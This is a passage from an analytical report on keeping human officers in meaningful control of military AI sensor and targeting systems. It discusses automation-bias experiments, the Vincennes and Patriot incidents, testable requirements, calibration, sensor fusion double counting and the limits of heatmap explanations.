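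Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. On the easier aircraft, cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9.0 per cent. These percentages appear to include trials where the advice was right. For trials with wrong advice alone, Kahn and colleagues estimate rates of 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

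Training in AI probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Cadets were already much better at the task before any advice appeared, with 77 per cent correct in practice compared with 52 per cent for the other group. The gap remained after adjusting for practice scores, but the two surveys were three years apart, and the researchers accept that they cannot prove what caused the gap.

They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and conclude that undue distrust is more common than undue trust. The 45 per cent figure looks too high. The cadets' total of 516 trials is about what we would expect if the comparison included every easier aircraft on which they had AI advice. If so, a cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, received matching advice from the AI and kept the answer would count as having rejected the advice.

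*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports much more alarming numbers. Participants saw eight images in quick succession, each with a symbol for enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the images again without its symbol and had to recall which symbol it had. A robot gave its opinion, and participants made a final identification and decided whether to fire a simulated missile. The robot had told them it could make mistakes, but its opinions were actually random.

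When a robot giving random advice disagreed with them, 135 participants in the laboratory reversed their identifications 58.3 per cent of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent. Among 423 people online, the reversal rate was 67.3 per cent, and accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent. Participants were usually right at first, so the robot was usually wrong when it contradicted them. It disagreed on only half the trials, so the loss over the whole task was about half as large.

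Holbrook and colleagues did not intend the task to model real targeting. Their participants never learned whether the robot had been right, and most people would assume that a laboratory's robot does not give random advice. The experiment is more useful as evidence of what happens when operators have no way to check advice. Its results on the robot's appearance also bear on Koch's objection to giving machines human qualities. Online participants changed their answers in 67.9 per cent of disagreements with a talking humanoid and 65.1 per cent of disagreements with a plain machine that displayed its answer in a text box, which suggests that removing the face and friendly voice would leave most of these reversals in place.

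### Professional image readers

Experienced professionals make some of the same mistakes. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, asked 32 US government intelligence analysts to tell real photographs from AI-generated ones, with no time limit. The analysts were right 72 per cent of the time. After half an hour's training on typical flaws in generated images, their accuracy rose by 9 percentage points, mainly because they called fewer real photographs fake. In a surveillance task, that would mean fewer false alarms.

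Every analyst took the training halfway through, so practice may account for part of the gain. The analysts also had no AI advice. Still, the result suggests that short, specific training can improve professionals' judgement without simply making them more suspicious.

The best evidence on professionals who do have AI advice comes from medicine. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, although extra information about the patient did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the AI's opinion as independent of their own, when both came partly from the same image. This resembles data incest in sensor fusion, except that here a person does the double counting. If an officer sees a frigate on the camera, and software using the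 same camera then labels it "Frigate", the label is weaker confirmation than it seems.

### The *Vincennes* and the Patriot batteries

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes*, which was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Gulf, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the US Navy's investigation, found that the ship's Aegis combat system had worked as designed. Its recordings showed an aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but operators reported an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards the ship.

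The display made this mistake easier to make. The large screens in front of the captain did not show altitude, so the crew had to read changing numbers from a small panel and work out whether the aircraft was climbing. A faulty procedure probably also contributed. An operator seems to have left the transponder query aimed at the airfield after the airliner had taken off, and so picked up a military code from another aircraft. The captain had less than four minutes to decide. Fogarty concluded that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major part.

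The Navy's findings indicate that Aegis supplied correct measurements of an airliner and that people made the identification. Kahn and colleagues, in their study of cadets, go beyond these findings when they describe the Aegis crew as rejecting the system's correct identification.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado in March, killing its crew of two, and a US Navy F/A-18 in April, killing the pilot. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry into the first accident found that the Patriot software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, because its criteria were too broad. The Patriot crew's training had focused on recognising generic threats and neglected false alarms. The battery also lacked its full communications equipment, which cut it off from the wider air picture, and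 the Tornado's identification transponder had probably failed.

A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. Horowitz and Kahn also describe an organisational habit of using the automatic settings by default. An automatic procedure suits a mass missile attack, but in Iraq there were few enemy missiles, and coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights among some 60 Patriot units. With so many friendly flights, even a very small rate of misclassification was likely to kill someone, for the same reason that most of the 109 alerts were false.

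Telling operators to trust the machine more might have saved Flight 655, and it would have made the Patriot accidents more likely.

### From students to current AI

The cadets' results undermine Horowitz and Kahn's 2023 assumption that the public would identify aircraft no differently from the military personnel who would do it in practice. Error rates from students and online volunteers are therefore poor estimates for a trained crew, and a programme has to measure its own operators. The general tendency to get less than the full benefit of good advice seems more robust, since both radiologists and the volunteers on the simulated radar showed it.

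The bigger gap is between the experiments and a real watch. Patton and colleagues put a hostile ship in every trial and told participants so. The students in the uncrewed-vehicle experiment received wrong advice in about one in four missions, and learned after each mission whether the advice had been right. None of the experiments with AI advice combined rare targets with hours of waiting, and few could detect errors of omission. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that the cadet experiment could not, because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice. Laboratory results may therefore understate the most important danger at sea, that an operator will fail to notice a ship the software has missed.

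Current AI is often far more accurate than the aids in these experiments, and sometimes more accurate than professionals. In a US Air Force experiment on planning, a different task from sensing, the best of several AI tools worked faster than military professionals and made fewer errors, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). Greater accuracy doesn't make checking easier, because the operator gets very little practice at catching mistakes. A recommender that is right 75 per cent of the time makes 50 mistakes in 200 missions, while one that is right 99 per cent of the time makes two. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which the cadet study cites, found that people made more automation bias errors when automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

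Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found a related effect in online fact-checking, where people put in less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy in their setting was to let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and give people the uncertain ones, together with the AI's prediction. A navy could divide contacts this way, much as MIT's underwater classifier refers doubtful objects to a diver. It would probably make fewer errors overall, but no officer would see the errors the AI made confidently.

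## How does a human-centred aim become a requirement that can be checked?

Boardman and McNeish, of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, define a requirement as an unambiguous statement that can be tested or measured and that a product must meet to be acceptable. "The officer shall remain in control" does not meet this definition, because a supplier could claim that almost any display satisfied it and a tester would struggle to prove otherwise. If a navy wants its officers to catch mistakes that a classifier makes with high confidence, it has to make several decisions, many of them about people rather than software, to turn that aim into a requirement.

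### Six dimensions of human control

A NATO exploratory team made a start by splitting human control into six dimensions. For the officer using the Brazilian periscope prototype, they amount to these questions:

- Freedom of choice: can the officer take any course of action available at that moment, including treating a ship labelled "Ferry" as a warship?
- Ability to affect the system: can the officer change what the software does, either while it runs or by setting limits beforehand?
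- Time: does the officer have long enough to take in the information, decide and act?
- Understanding of the situation: does the officer know accurately enough which ships are nearby and what they are doing?
- Understanding of the system: does the officer know where a displayed distance came from and how good it is?
- Ability to predict the system: can the officer tell how the software will behave in fog, or when it meets a type of ship for which it has no label?

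Each dimension is a matter of degree, so a programme has to decide how much is enough. Improving one dimension can also worsen another. An explanation of a label may improve the officer's understanding of the system, but if it takes eight seconds to read, the officer has only 12 of the 20 seconds per contact left to assess the ship.

The NATO research group HFM-330 (Human Factors and Medicine) built on this work. In its working description, people have control when they can make informed choices in time to influence an AI-based system, and so bring about an effect they want or prevent one they don't. The group's final report, the NATO Science and Technology Organization's *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems* (2025), distinguishes real-time control from control in advance, control by one person from control by several, and direct from indirect control.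 On a frigate with automatic missile defences, for instance, the commander shares control with the people who set the parameters months earlier, so a test of the commander alone would miss their part of it.

Nordic Defence Sector reports that the group identifies 17 methods for securing control, ranging from design guidelines to measures of situational awareness and organisational training, and stresses that no solution suits every system. The group also uses a "bow-tie" model that Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues described earlier in *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems* (2024). The model places the operator and the machine within organisations, societies and the wider environment. This may help a programme notice people it has forgotten, such as the instructors who will train the operators, but it does not define what a system must achieve to pass a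 check.

HFM-330's sample requirements also leave the pass marks open, with placeholders in brackets. One requires that a trained person be able to limit the system's effects by time, area or permitted action. This is testable almost as written, because a tester can draw a boundary on a chart and check whether the system stays inside it. Another is much harder to test. It requires the system to give people a "[sufficiently accurate]" understanding of the likely future situation in which it will act without supervision. Somebody must first decide what they should foresee, how far ahead, and how wrong the forecast may be.

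Such gaps are common in AI projects. *Requirements Practices and Gaps When Engineering Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Ahmad, Abdelrazek and colleagues, 2023) reports from earlier research that AI requirements are hard to specify and often vague. Even "pedestrian" is difficult to define for a self-driving car, and "hostile ship" is surely no easier. Most of the 29 professionals surveyed for the paper agreed that requirements should include all the human-centred aspects on the researchers' list. But most also recorded requirements in Microsoft Office or in UML, a notation for software diagrams, and the researchers doubt that these tools suit AI.

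Koch also says in his 2023 slides that it is very difficult to specify the behaviour of an AI system in any detail. A human-centred requirement avoids part of this difficulty because it specifies what an officer must be able to do with the system, which a tester can measure without knowing how the network reached its answer.

### Finding out what the operator has to decide

To fill in the placeholders, a programme team first has to know what the operators do. Task analysis breaks a job into steps and decisions, and records what a person needs for each. For a project lasting six months to a year, MITRE's *Cognitive Engineering Toolkit* (2021) suggests that the team interview experienced people, sort the answers into themes and draw up a table of the decisions that the design must support. The team then sketches designs with users and evaluates mock-ups. In one interview technique, the critical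 decision method, an expert goes back over a difficult incident while the interviewer asks what they noticed, what they expected and where a beginner might have gone wrong.

Suppose interviews with submarine officers show that the hardest decision is when to look at a contact again. The table would record the decision, the reason it is hard (a wrong guess at the ship's height gives a wrong distance) and the information that would help. In the earlier example, a wrong label added a kilometre to the distance. If the ship is approaching at 15 metres a second, the officer has over a minute less warning than expected. The officer therefore also needs to see the shorter distance whenever the label is doubtful, a requirement that a designer can build to and a tester can check.

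The next step is to divide the work between person and machine, which engineers call function allocation. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues, who were studying air traffic control, compared what people do better with what machines do better. A team that relies only on such a comparison may leave people with whatever the machine cannot do, which may be a job nobody does well, such as watching for hours for a rare mistake. Boardman and McNeish want programmes to review the allocation regularly and to manage the possible loss of human involvement as a risk.

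The division of work can also change during a task. In a fictional case from the European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), an operator flies an armed drone towards enemy armoured vehicles through electronic jamming. She can steer the final approach herself and risk losing the signal, or leave it to the drone's AI, which may lose a fast vehicle in the dust and cannot tell friend from foe. After another operator loses a drone by steering it manually, she switches to the autonomous mode and confirms the target. Her video cuts out several hundred metres from the target, and she has to rely on a teammate watching the video from another drone to learn that the attack has succeeded.

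The agency's working group lists lower workload and better situational awareness among the AI's benefits, and the opposite effects among its harms. Both can be true because many of the benefits depend on a working link, and the harms arise when it fails. A requirement that the operator understand the situation therefore has to state the condition of the link. Nobody can abort the attack once the link has failed, so the operator must exercise any control before then.

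For that reason, the working group would like her to see an estimate of the drone's chance of hitting the target in the current conditions. It also wants training to cover what the drone does if it loses its target, because the drone might look for the same vehicle or choose another. A programme could turn both points into requirements and test them before the drone flies, though the case gives no thresholds.

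### From values to a register

The six dimensions describe control but do not specify whose interests it should protect. Value-based engineering begins with this question. Spiekermann and Winkler (2022), in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*, describe it as a step-by-step method that combines ethics with risk management and ordinary systems engineering. According to Technology and Society, the engineers' association IEEE published it as the standard IEEE 7000 in 2021, after a working group had answered more than a thousand comments in three ballots. The working group only narrowly agreed that the standard should apply to defence systems.

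The process starts with a description of the system and the setting in which people will use it. A specialist called a value lead then asks the people affected, or their representatives, three kinds of question, each from a different ethical tradition: what good or harm would follow from using the system, which rules should hold whatever the consequences, and what years of using it would do to a person's character. The value lead groups the answers under core values and ranks those values. Engineers use the ranked values to derive what *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (2020) calls "ethical value quality requirements". Finally, the team identifies what could prevent the system from meeting each requirement and chooses controls to counter it.

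The method places a "value quality" between a core value and a piece of technology. A value quality is the form the value takes in a particular setting. Koch's slides include Spiekermann's example of a tree, in which the core value is vitality and the value quality is intact bark, which the measurable hardness of the wood makes possible.

The organisation keeps the results in a value register. According to Koch's slides, managers and auditors can use it to see which values the system was meant to serve and how strictly the engineers controlled the threats to them. An auditor can trace a function on the display back to the concern that led to it, or check whether anyone acted on a particular concern. If an officer asked to see doubtful distances and the register links no requirement to that request, the auditor can ask the engineers why. The register cannot show that a requirement is good,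 and it is of little use if the value lead never spoke to the right people.

### An anti-aircraft tank without a crew

In *How AI Learns the Bundeswehr's “Innere Führung”*, Hofstetter and Verbovszky (2023) apply the method to German defence AI as part of GhostPlay, a project on AI for fast military decisions. Their example is the "Smart Gepard", an imagined version of a retired anti-aircraft tank in which AI replaces the crew of three. They interviewed ten officers, a sample they describe as non-representative.

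All ten officers supported the use of AI, and all held the military leader who uses it responsible for the result. One said that nobody could trace responsibility back to a developer who had programmed the system five years earlier. Koch would disagree, because Koch includes developers among those responsible. A register would at least preserve a record of the developer's decisions. In return for accepting responsibility, the officers wanted realistic training and assured quality. One asked for standards on how often the AI must reach a given result in a given scenario, and with what probability of error. HFM-330 has only placeholders for figures of this kind.

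Hofstetter and Verbovszky then work through an example in which an officer insists that the AI never fire without permission. They place this concern under the core value of human dignity, with human authorisation of fire as the value quality. Three functions could put that quality into practice: a display of the probability that the target is a legitimate enemy (their example is 98.9 per cent), a countdown of the seconds during which firing would still be useful, and a button that hands the engagement to the AI. The value lead next asks what could go wrong with these functions. The countdown, for example, might be accurate only on familiar data, so the developers may have to test it on data the system has never seen.

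The example shows how a general value can lead to a particular test. A tester can measure whether the countdown is correct, but that does not establish whether an officer who presses the button has made a real decision. Hofstetter and Verbovszky therefore claim too much when they conclude that the ethics of an AI become measurable in this way. If the countdown correctly shows four seconds, the officer may have had no time to decide. Checking the time dimension from HFM-330's list would catch this, because it covers how long a trained person needs. A programme could sensibly use value-based engineering to trace why a requirement exists and the six dimensions to check that it covers what the operator needs.

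Ranking the values is also harder than the example suggests. The officers' ideas of human dignity included both protecting the tank's crew, which favours removing people from the vehicle, and human decision-making, which favours keeping them involved. The method also includes the manufacturer's economic interests in the ranking. A register makes such a compromise visible, but somebody still has to judge whether it was acceptable. Hofstetter, who served as GhostPlay's value lead, is also a founder of a technology company. The study reports no trial of the three functions with operators.

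### How many alerts can one operator check?

In The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*, an opinion article about Ukraine, the concern is that human approval can survive in name after the number of targets has outgrown what any operator can review. A programme can look for this problem in advance by calculating the load. Suppose an operator who watches a stretch of coast needs 60 seconds to check an alert, and the navy allows checking to take up at most 70 per cent of an hour. The rest is for radio calls, short breaks and looking for ships that the software has missed. The limit is

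alerts per hour = 3,600 × share of the hour ÷ seconds per check,

which gives 3,600 × 0.7 ÷ 60, or 42 alerts an hour. If trials showed that a proper check takes 80 seconds, the limit would fall to 31.

The table sets out this requirement and one for understanding of the system. All the thresholds are illustrative.

| Requirement | Measure | Illustrative threshold | Test | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
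| The system shall raise no more alerts than one trained operator can check properly | Alerts per operator per hour, and average time per check | At most 42 an hour, at 60 seconds each | Simulated watches that include the busiest expected hour | Lead systems engineer |
| A trained operator shall recognise when a displayed distance depends on a doubtful ship label | Share of doubtful and of sound distances that the operator calls unreliable | At least 90% of doubtful ones and at most 10% of sound ones | Unannounced pauses in a simulation, with questions about the contacts on screen | Head of display design |

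Suppose the surveillance system in the earlier example raises its 109 alerts within an hour. To meet the alert limit of 42, the engineers would have to raise the classifier's decision threshold until the false-alarm rate fell from 1 per cent to about a third of 1 per cent. The system would then miss one hostile contact in ten on average, twice as many as before. Alternatively, the navy could keep the old threshold and put three operators on watch. The requirement does not determine which option is better, but somebody now has to choose and give a reason.

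A supplier could meet a limit on alerts with a system that never raised any, so the contract also needs a minimum detection rate. Operators can get through far more than 42 alerts an hour if they only glance at them, so testers should also measure how accurately operators check alerts at full load.

Alerts also tend to bunch together. If 42 an hour arrive at random and each takes exactly a minute, standard queueing theory gives an average wait of 70 seconds before the operator starts on one. At 54 an hour, which would fill 90 per cent of the operator's time, the average wait is four and a half minutes. Either wait may be fine for a suspicious fishing boat, but the sea-skimming missile in the earlier example would arrive in 67 seconds. A programme that expects fast threats needs a limit on waiting time too, or some other defence against those threats.

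The second requirement needs two percentages because an operator who distrusted every distance would recognise all the doubtful ones but get no benefit from the system. The test for this requirement is less certain than the one for alert load. Salmon's older review, *Situation awareness measurement*, evaluated 17 ways of measuring people's awareness of a situation and found existing techniques inadequate for command and control. Questions during a pause may also prompt operators to think about something they would otherwise have ignored. Testers should therefore also observe what operators do with a doubtful distance, for example whether they check the contact again sooner.

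The last column names an owner because a requirement without one is easy to drop when money runs short. The owner should have the authority to make changes that affect the result being tested. An operator cannot retune the classifier or hire more staff, so making the operator answerable for the alert load would recreate Elish's moral crumple zone. The owner would have to present the test results at the review gates.

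### Rules that do not reduce to a number

Koch thinks that engineers can translate many military rules into software, at least at the tactical level. Easy cases include a no-fly zone and a lock that blocks all automated use of weapons if someone has tampered with the controls. For the rule that attackers must distinguish combatants from civilians, Koch considers a probability threshold below which the system may not classify someone as a combatant.

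He himself objects that this might mean accepting two attacks on civilians in every 100. A threshold of 98 per cent would give that rate if the scores are calibrated and every target only just reaches the threshold. Most targets would probably score higher, which would lower the rate, while an overconfident classifier would raise it. Raising the threshold to 99.9 per cent reduces the implied rate to at most one in 1,000 if the scores are calibrated, but leaves the system unable to act against many real combatants.

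Commanders who decide without a numerical threshold also make mistakes, as the crew of the *Vincennes* did, so leaving the threshold out does not remove the harm. A written threshold at least lets an investigator find out who accepted the risk. But whoever sets it does so in advance, without having seen the people and places it will affect, and the system then applies it whether the street is empty or crowded.

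Countries may also disagree about the threshold. Oktenli (2026), in *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question*, asks whose threshold governs when two NATO allies operate the same system but set different limits on lethal action. Oktenli proposes that each state declare its threshold in machine-readable form before the allies field a shared system. This would let the allies identify and discuss the disagreement in time, though a test could not determine which state was right.

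Proportionality is harder still. The law prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Software might estimate how many people are near a target, but the military advantage depends on the course of the battle, and there is no common unit for comparing it with civilian harm. An attack likely to kill two bystanders might be lawful against a launcher about to fire on a city and unlawful against a parked truck. Any fixed limit on expected deaths would get one of these cases wrong. Koch leaves proportionality out of the rules that software can apply, and sees no technical solution at present for decisions about values.

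He suggests starting with software that handles the simple rules and leaves the complex ones to a human controller. The system might take over more of the complex rules as operators come to understand and trust it. But growing trust would be a poor reason to hand over proportionality, because trust can rise without any gain in accuracy, as it did in Patton and colleagues' experiment.

A programme can still write requirements for the circumstances in which a person judges proportionality. It could require the system to refer any planned attack to a commander if it detects anyone else within a set distance of the target, to show when it last had a clear view of the area, and to leave a minimum time for the decision. Testers can check all three requirements, but the commander still has to judge whether the attack is proportionate.

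## What must the system show its operators and let them do?

A commander judging whether an attack is proportionate works from a screen that other people designed. If it shows "Hostile, 80%", the commander cannot tell whether the figure comes from one sensor or two, whether the classifier was trained on ships of this kind, or whether the enemy supplied some of the data. Koch wants operators to be able to query all the technical information that bears on a targeting decision. Nobody could read all of it in 20 seconds, so designers have to decide what goes on the screen, what stays one click away, and what the software should handle by itself.

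### Calibration error

Calibration error is the gap between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right, averaged over many cases. Testers sort contacts into groups with similar scores, find the gap in each group, and weight it by the group's share of all contacts:

calibration error = Σ (contacts in the group ÷ all contacts) × |share correct − average score|

Suppose a classifier has labelled 200 ships, and the testers know what each one really was.

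| Displayed score | Ships | Correct labels | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 80 | 80% | 10 points |
| 0.7 | 60 | 45 | 75% | 5 points |
| 0.5 | 40 | 20 | 50% | 0 points |

The calibration error is 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 0, or 6.5 percentage points. Most of it comes from the labels marked 0.9, which an officer is least likely to check. Chance could easily explain the five-point gap, because a share measured on 60 ships is accurate only to within about 11 points. The ten-point gap is probably real, but engineers can often correct it without retraining the network, by using a separate set of cases to establish that a raw score of 0.9 should appear on the screen as 0.8.

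A low calibration error does not make a classifier useful. In the earlier example, with 10 hostile ships among 10,000, a program that labelled every contact "Harmless, 99.9%" would have no calibration error but would miss all 10.

The measurement also holds only for the mix of ships in the test. If engineers calibrate a classifier on exercise data in which half the ships are hostile, a score of 0.9 for "hostile" means odds of 9 to 1. Since the odds started even, the image has multiplied them by 9. On a real patrol, the starting odds might be 1 to 999. The same image would raise them to 9 to 999, a probability of less than 1 per cent, so an officer who read the score as a 90 per cent chance would overestimate the probability about a hundredfold.

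The screen therefore has to show the share of hostile ships assumed in calculating the score, and the commander must be able to change that assumption when new intelligence arrives. The software should log each change. A crew already under fire, like that of the *Vincennes*, could raise the assumed share until almost any contact looked hostile, and without a log nobody could reconstruct why.

### One detection counted twice

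Odds also make it easy to follow how software combines reports, because each independent report multiplies the odds by some factor. Suppose the odds that a ship is hostile are 1 to 4, a probability of 20 per cent. A report from a camera on the operator's own ship multiplies the odds by 4, which makes them even, or 50 per cent. A second report, sent by an ally over a data link, multiplies them by 4 again. The odds are now 4 to 1, and the screen shows 80 per cent.

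That is correct if the ally detected the ship with its own sensor. But perhaps the ally had nothing in range, received the camera report from the officer's own ship, and sent it back under a new track number. Both reports then stem from one detection, and the probability is still 50 per cent. Whether an officer can notice depends on the display:

| What the screen shows | What the officer can work out |
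|---|---|
| Hostile, 80% | Nothing about where the figure comes from |
| Hostile, 80%. Sources: own camera, allied data link | Two sources seem to agree |
| Hostile, 80%. Own camera, image of 14:02:10. Allied data link, based on own camera's image of 14:02:10 | Both reports stem from one detection, so the figure should be 50% |

The middle version may be the worst of the three, because naming two sources makes a wrong figure look better supported. The display has to trace each report to the original measurement and show when it was made. If the display shows only when the report arrived, a repeated report of an old measurement looks like a new measurement.

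Koch wants the operator to see which sensor, if any, "tipped the scales" towards calling an object hostile, with a confidence level for each kind of sensor. The system could provide this by letting the operator switch a source off and see how the probability that the object is hostile changes. If the camera's report and an ally's report are independent, removing the camera lowers the probability from 80 to 50 per cent. If the ally's report only repeats the camera's, it must be removed too, and the probability should fall to 20 per cent. Software with no record of this dependence will stop at 50 per cent, so the switch is reliable only if the system records which reports depend on which sources.

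Many reports overlap only partly, for instance when two programs classify the same camera image. If the second report, given the first, should multiply the odds by 2 instead of 4, the probability is 67 per cent. Officers cannot determine that factor from a screen, so engineers have to estimate it beforehand from how often both programs make the same mistake.

Software should remove known duplicates, because one person can properly check only a few alerts. The officer can help when an ally's message doesn't give the origin of its report. The display could then show "50 to 80%, origin of second report unknown", so that the officer knows a radio call is worth making. Assuming that every second report is a repeat would be just as wrong as assuming that every one is independent, because an attacker that two sensors had really detected would stay at 50 per cent.

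The software can also wrongly treat an operator's judgement as independent evidence. If an officer confirms the label "Frigate" after looking at the camera image, and the software counts the click as a new report, the score goes up although nobody has seen anything new. The system should record each confirmation separately, with the image it was based on.

### Artificial self-criticism

Koch expects a fusion system to check itself for double counting and other faults, including failing sensors, programming errors, misused training data, and enemies who take over a sensor and feed it false data. He calls detecting and compensating for such faults "Artificial Self-criticism". It consists of checks that engineers write. Mueller and Koch (2018), in slides on naval combat systems, call the integrity of sensor data a decisive prerequisite that people often assume without saying so. They propose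 checking whether the data match expectations at every level, from raw signals to classified tracks.

One such check compares two sources before the software combines them. In the earlier example, one source put a ship at 2,000 metres, give or take 200, and another at 2,300, give or take 100. The difference is 300 metres, and its expected spread is √(200² + 100²), or about 224 metres. The sources are therefore 1.3 spreads apart, and a gap at least that large happens by chance nearly one time in five, so it is no cause for alarm. If the second source had reported 3,000 metres, they would be 4.5 spreads apart, which would happen by chance less than once in 100,000 comparisons. Software that averaged them anyway would display 2,800 metres, give or take 90, a precise position where neither source had found a ship. It should instead show both positions and mark them as conflicting.

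The officer cannot tell from the check whether the rangefinder is faulty, the software assumed the wrong ship height, or there are two ships. The check also misses a hostile ship that broadcasts its true position under a false name, such as a ferry's, because the ship will pass every test of position. Only the camera, or someone looking through it, can reveal that the name is false.

Compensation needs more care than detection, because software that drops a jammed sensor without telling the operator shows a picture that looks complete but is based on less evidence. The operator should see that the sensor is missing from the estimate and be able to put it back. A civilian vehicle can usually stop when its sensors become unreliable. heise online's *Autonomous vehicles* describes a procedure from the University of Magdeburg that rates the reliability of camera and laser data and stops the vehicle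 if the rating falls below a threshold. A frigate that stopped tracking in fog would be blind, so its software has to report the uncertainty to someone who can act on it.

The system needs a separate check for unfamiliar objects, because a standard classifier divides 100 per cent among the labels it has, even for a type of ship that was never in its training data. Low scores for several labels may mean a poor view of a familiar ship, in which case the officer should wait for a better image. They may also mean a clear view of an unfamiliar ship, in which case the officer's own knowledge will help but waiting will not. Worse, a network sometimes gives an unfamiliar object a high score.

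Engineers can detect unfamiliar objects by measuring how far a new image lies from the training images in the network's internal representation, and flagging any image that is far from all of them. The display should then read "Unfamiliar", not just "Low confidence". This check raises false alarms too, and any estimate of the operator's workload has to include them.

### The boat with the harpoon

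Hensoldt and Fraunhofer IOSB's white paper *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) combines several of these functions on a screen. Hensoldt makes military sensors, and IOSB is a research institute that works on image analysis. The paper describes three imagined situations, with drawings of the displays, and reports no trials with operators.

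In one, a submarine is watching an area where an attack is unlikely but possible. Its mast scans the whole horizon, and the software finds three vessels, consistent with an earlier sonar scan. It labels two of them as civilian. For the third, neither "civilian" nor "military" gets a high enough score, so the software draws a red box around it and opens a warning. The warning shows both scores and the harm a mistake could cause, to the submarine in one case and to civilians in the other.

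The officer clicks to analyse the contact, and the software logs the click. A new view repeats the boat's image for each label, with colours over the parts that raised that label's score. A panel beside it shows what the boat's range, course and speed would mean in each case. For example, a fishing boat this close and on this heading would risk a collision, while the same movements by a warship would suggest an attack.

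The colours for the military label lie over the bow. The officer zooms in on it, recognises a whaling harpoon, and concludes that this is a fishing boat. To avoid a collision, the officer orders the submarine to dive to a safe depth.

The design is good because it keeps both possibilities open, shows what would follow from each, and keeps the picture available. The ending also suggests a function that the white paper does not make explicit. Diving would probably have been a sensible response to a warship too, so a display that showed an action suited to both possibilities would have let the officer act at once and identify the boat later, if at all.

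Only one part of the case rests on a computation. To show that the idea is realistic, the white paper's researchers trained a classifier on ship types from the Jane's database of fighting ships and ran it on a whaling ship photograph they had chosen for the purpose. The classifier assigned 28 per cent to "training ship", which they count as a rather civilian type, and 20 per cent to "patrol boat". The label "fishing boat" appears in the drawings but was not one of the classifier's top two answers.

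Those two scores add up to 48 per cent. If all the scores add up to 100, as they normally do in such a network, the other 52 points went to other types. An officer who has to choose between military and civilian needs the total for each side. If 40 of those 52 points went to frigates, corvettes and similar ships, the military total would be 60 per cent even though the leading label was civilian. Many training ships also belong to navies, so even the 28 per cent may count as military.

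Hensoldt and Fraunhofer IOSB present the low scores as a sign that the system can detect and report its own uncertainty about ships it has never seen. One hand-picked photograph is weak evidence of that, because another unfamiliar boat might score 95 per cent as a patrol boat. No warning would then appear, and the officer would have no reason to zoom in.

### Heatmaps and their limits

The coloured overlay in the submarine case is a heatmap, the most common way of explaining an image classifier's output. The white paper's researchers made it with a method called RISE. The software covers random parts of the picture, runs the classifier on each partly covered copy, and records the score for one label. It then gives every pixel the average score of the copies in which that pixel was visible. For example, two copies that show the harpoon might score 22 and 18 per cent for "patrol boat", and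 two that hide it 9 and 7. The average is 20 with the harpoon and 8 without it, so the map highlights the harpoon. A usable map typically takes thousands of copies, so making one is slow.

LIME, a related method, divides the picture into patches and hides them in random combinations. It then fits a simple formula in which each patch raises or lowers the classifier's score by a fixed amount. The formula is easy to display, but it only approximates the classifier. If the classifier responds to wheels and a launcher together but to neither alone, the formula will describe it badly because it counts each patch separately.

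Both methods work without access to the inside of the classifier, so a buyer can use them on software that a supplier keeps secret. Their main weakness is that a heatmap shows which part of an image influenced the classifier, but not why. In the harpoon example, the heatmap marked the bow, but a person suggested that the harpoon resembled a gun. A gun in the same place on a real patrol boat would probably have produced much the same patch of colour. The officer could tell the harpoon from a gun only because of the magnified picture.

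The white paper credits the heatmap with resolving the uncertainty, but it is at least as likely that the heatmap only showed officers where to look and that zooming in resolved it. That would fit Patton and colleagues' experiment, in which highlighting a ship helped people but explaining the highlight added no benefit. Settling the question in the submarine case would require testing officers with the zoom alone.

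The result also depends on choices the operator never sees, such as the size of the patches and what the software puts in place of the hidden ones. A grey square in the middle of a ship is unlike anything in the classifier's training data. Some explanation methods produce maps that evidently have little to do with what the network has learned. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the learned values in image networks with random numbers, and found that some popular methods still produced nearly the same maps. The tests did not include RISE or LIME, but they show that a plausible heatmap does not prove the explanation is right.

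There is also no heatmap for a ship the software has missed. To find such a ship, the operator needs the original picture, including the parts without boxes, and the white paper's display sensibly keeps the full panorama at the top of the screen. The picture needs to be the original because software that sharpens a blurred image can add details the camera never recorded. Raw radar or sonar signals help only operators trained to read them.

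*Meaningful human control and complex human machine assemblages* doubts whether interfaces can be transparent when the underlying algorithms are opaque. The doubt is justified if transparency means following how a network arrived at 28 per cent. But an officer who can't follow that process can still catch many errors by knowing which image, sensor and assumptions produced the figure.

### A camp and a town

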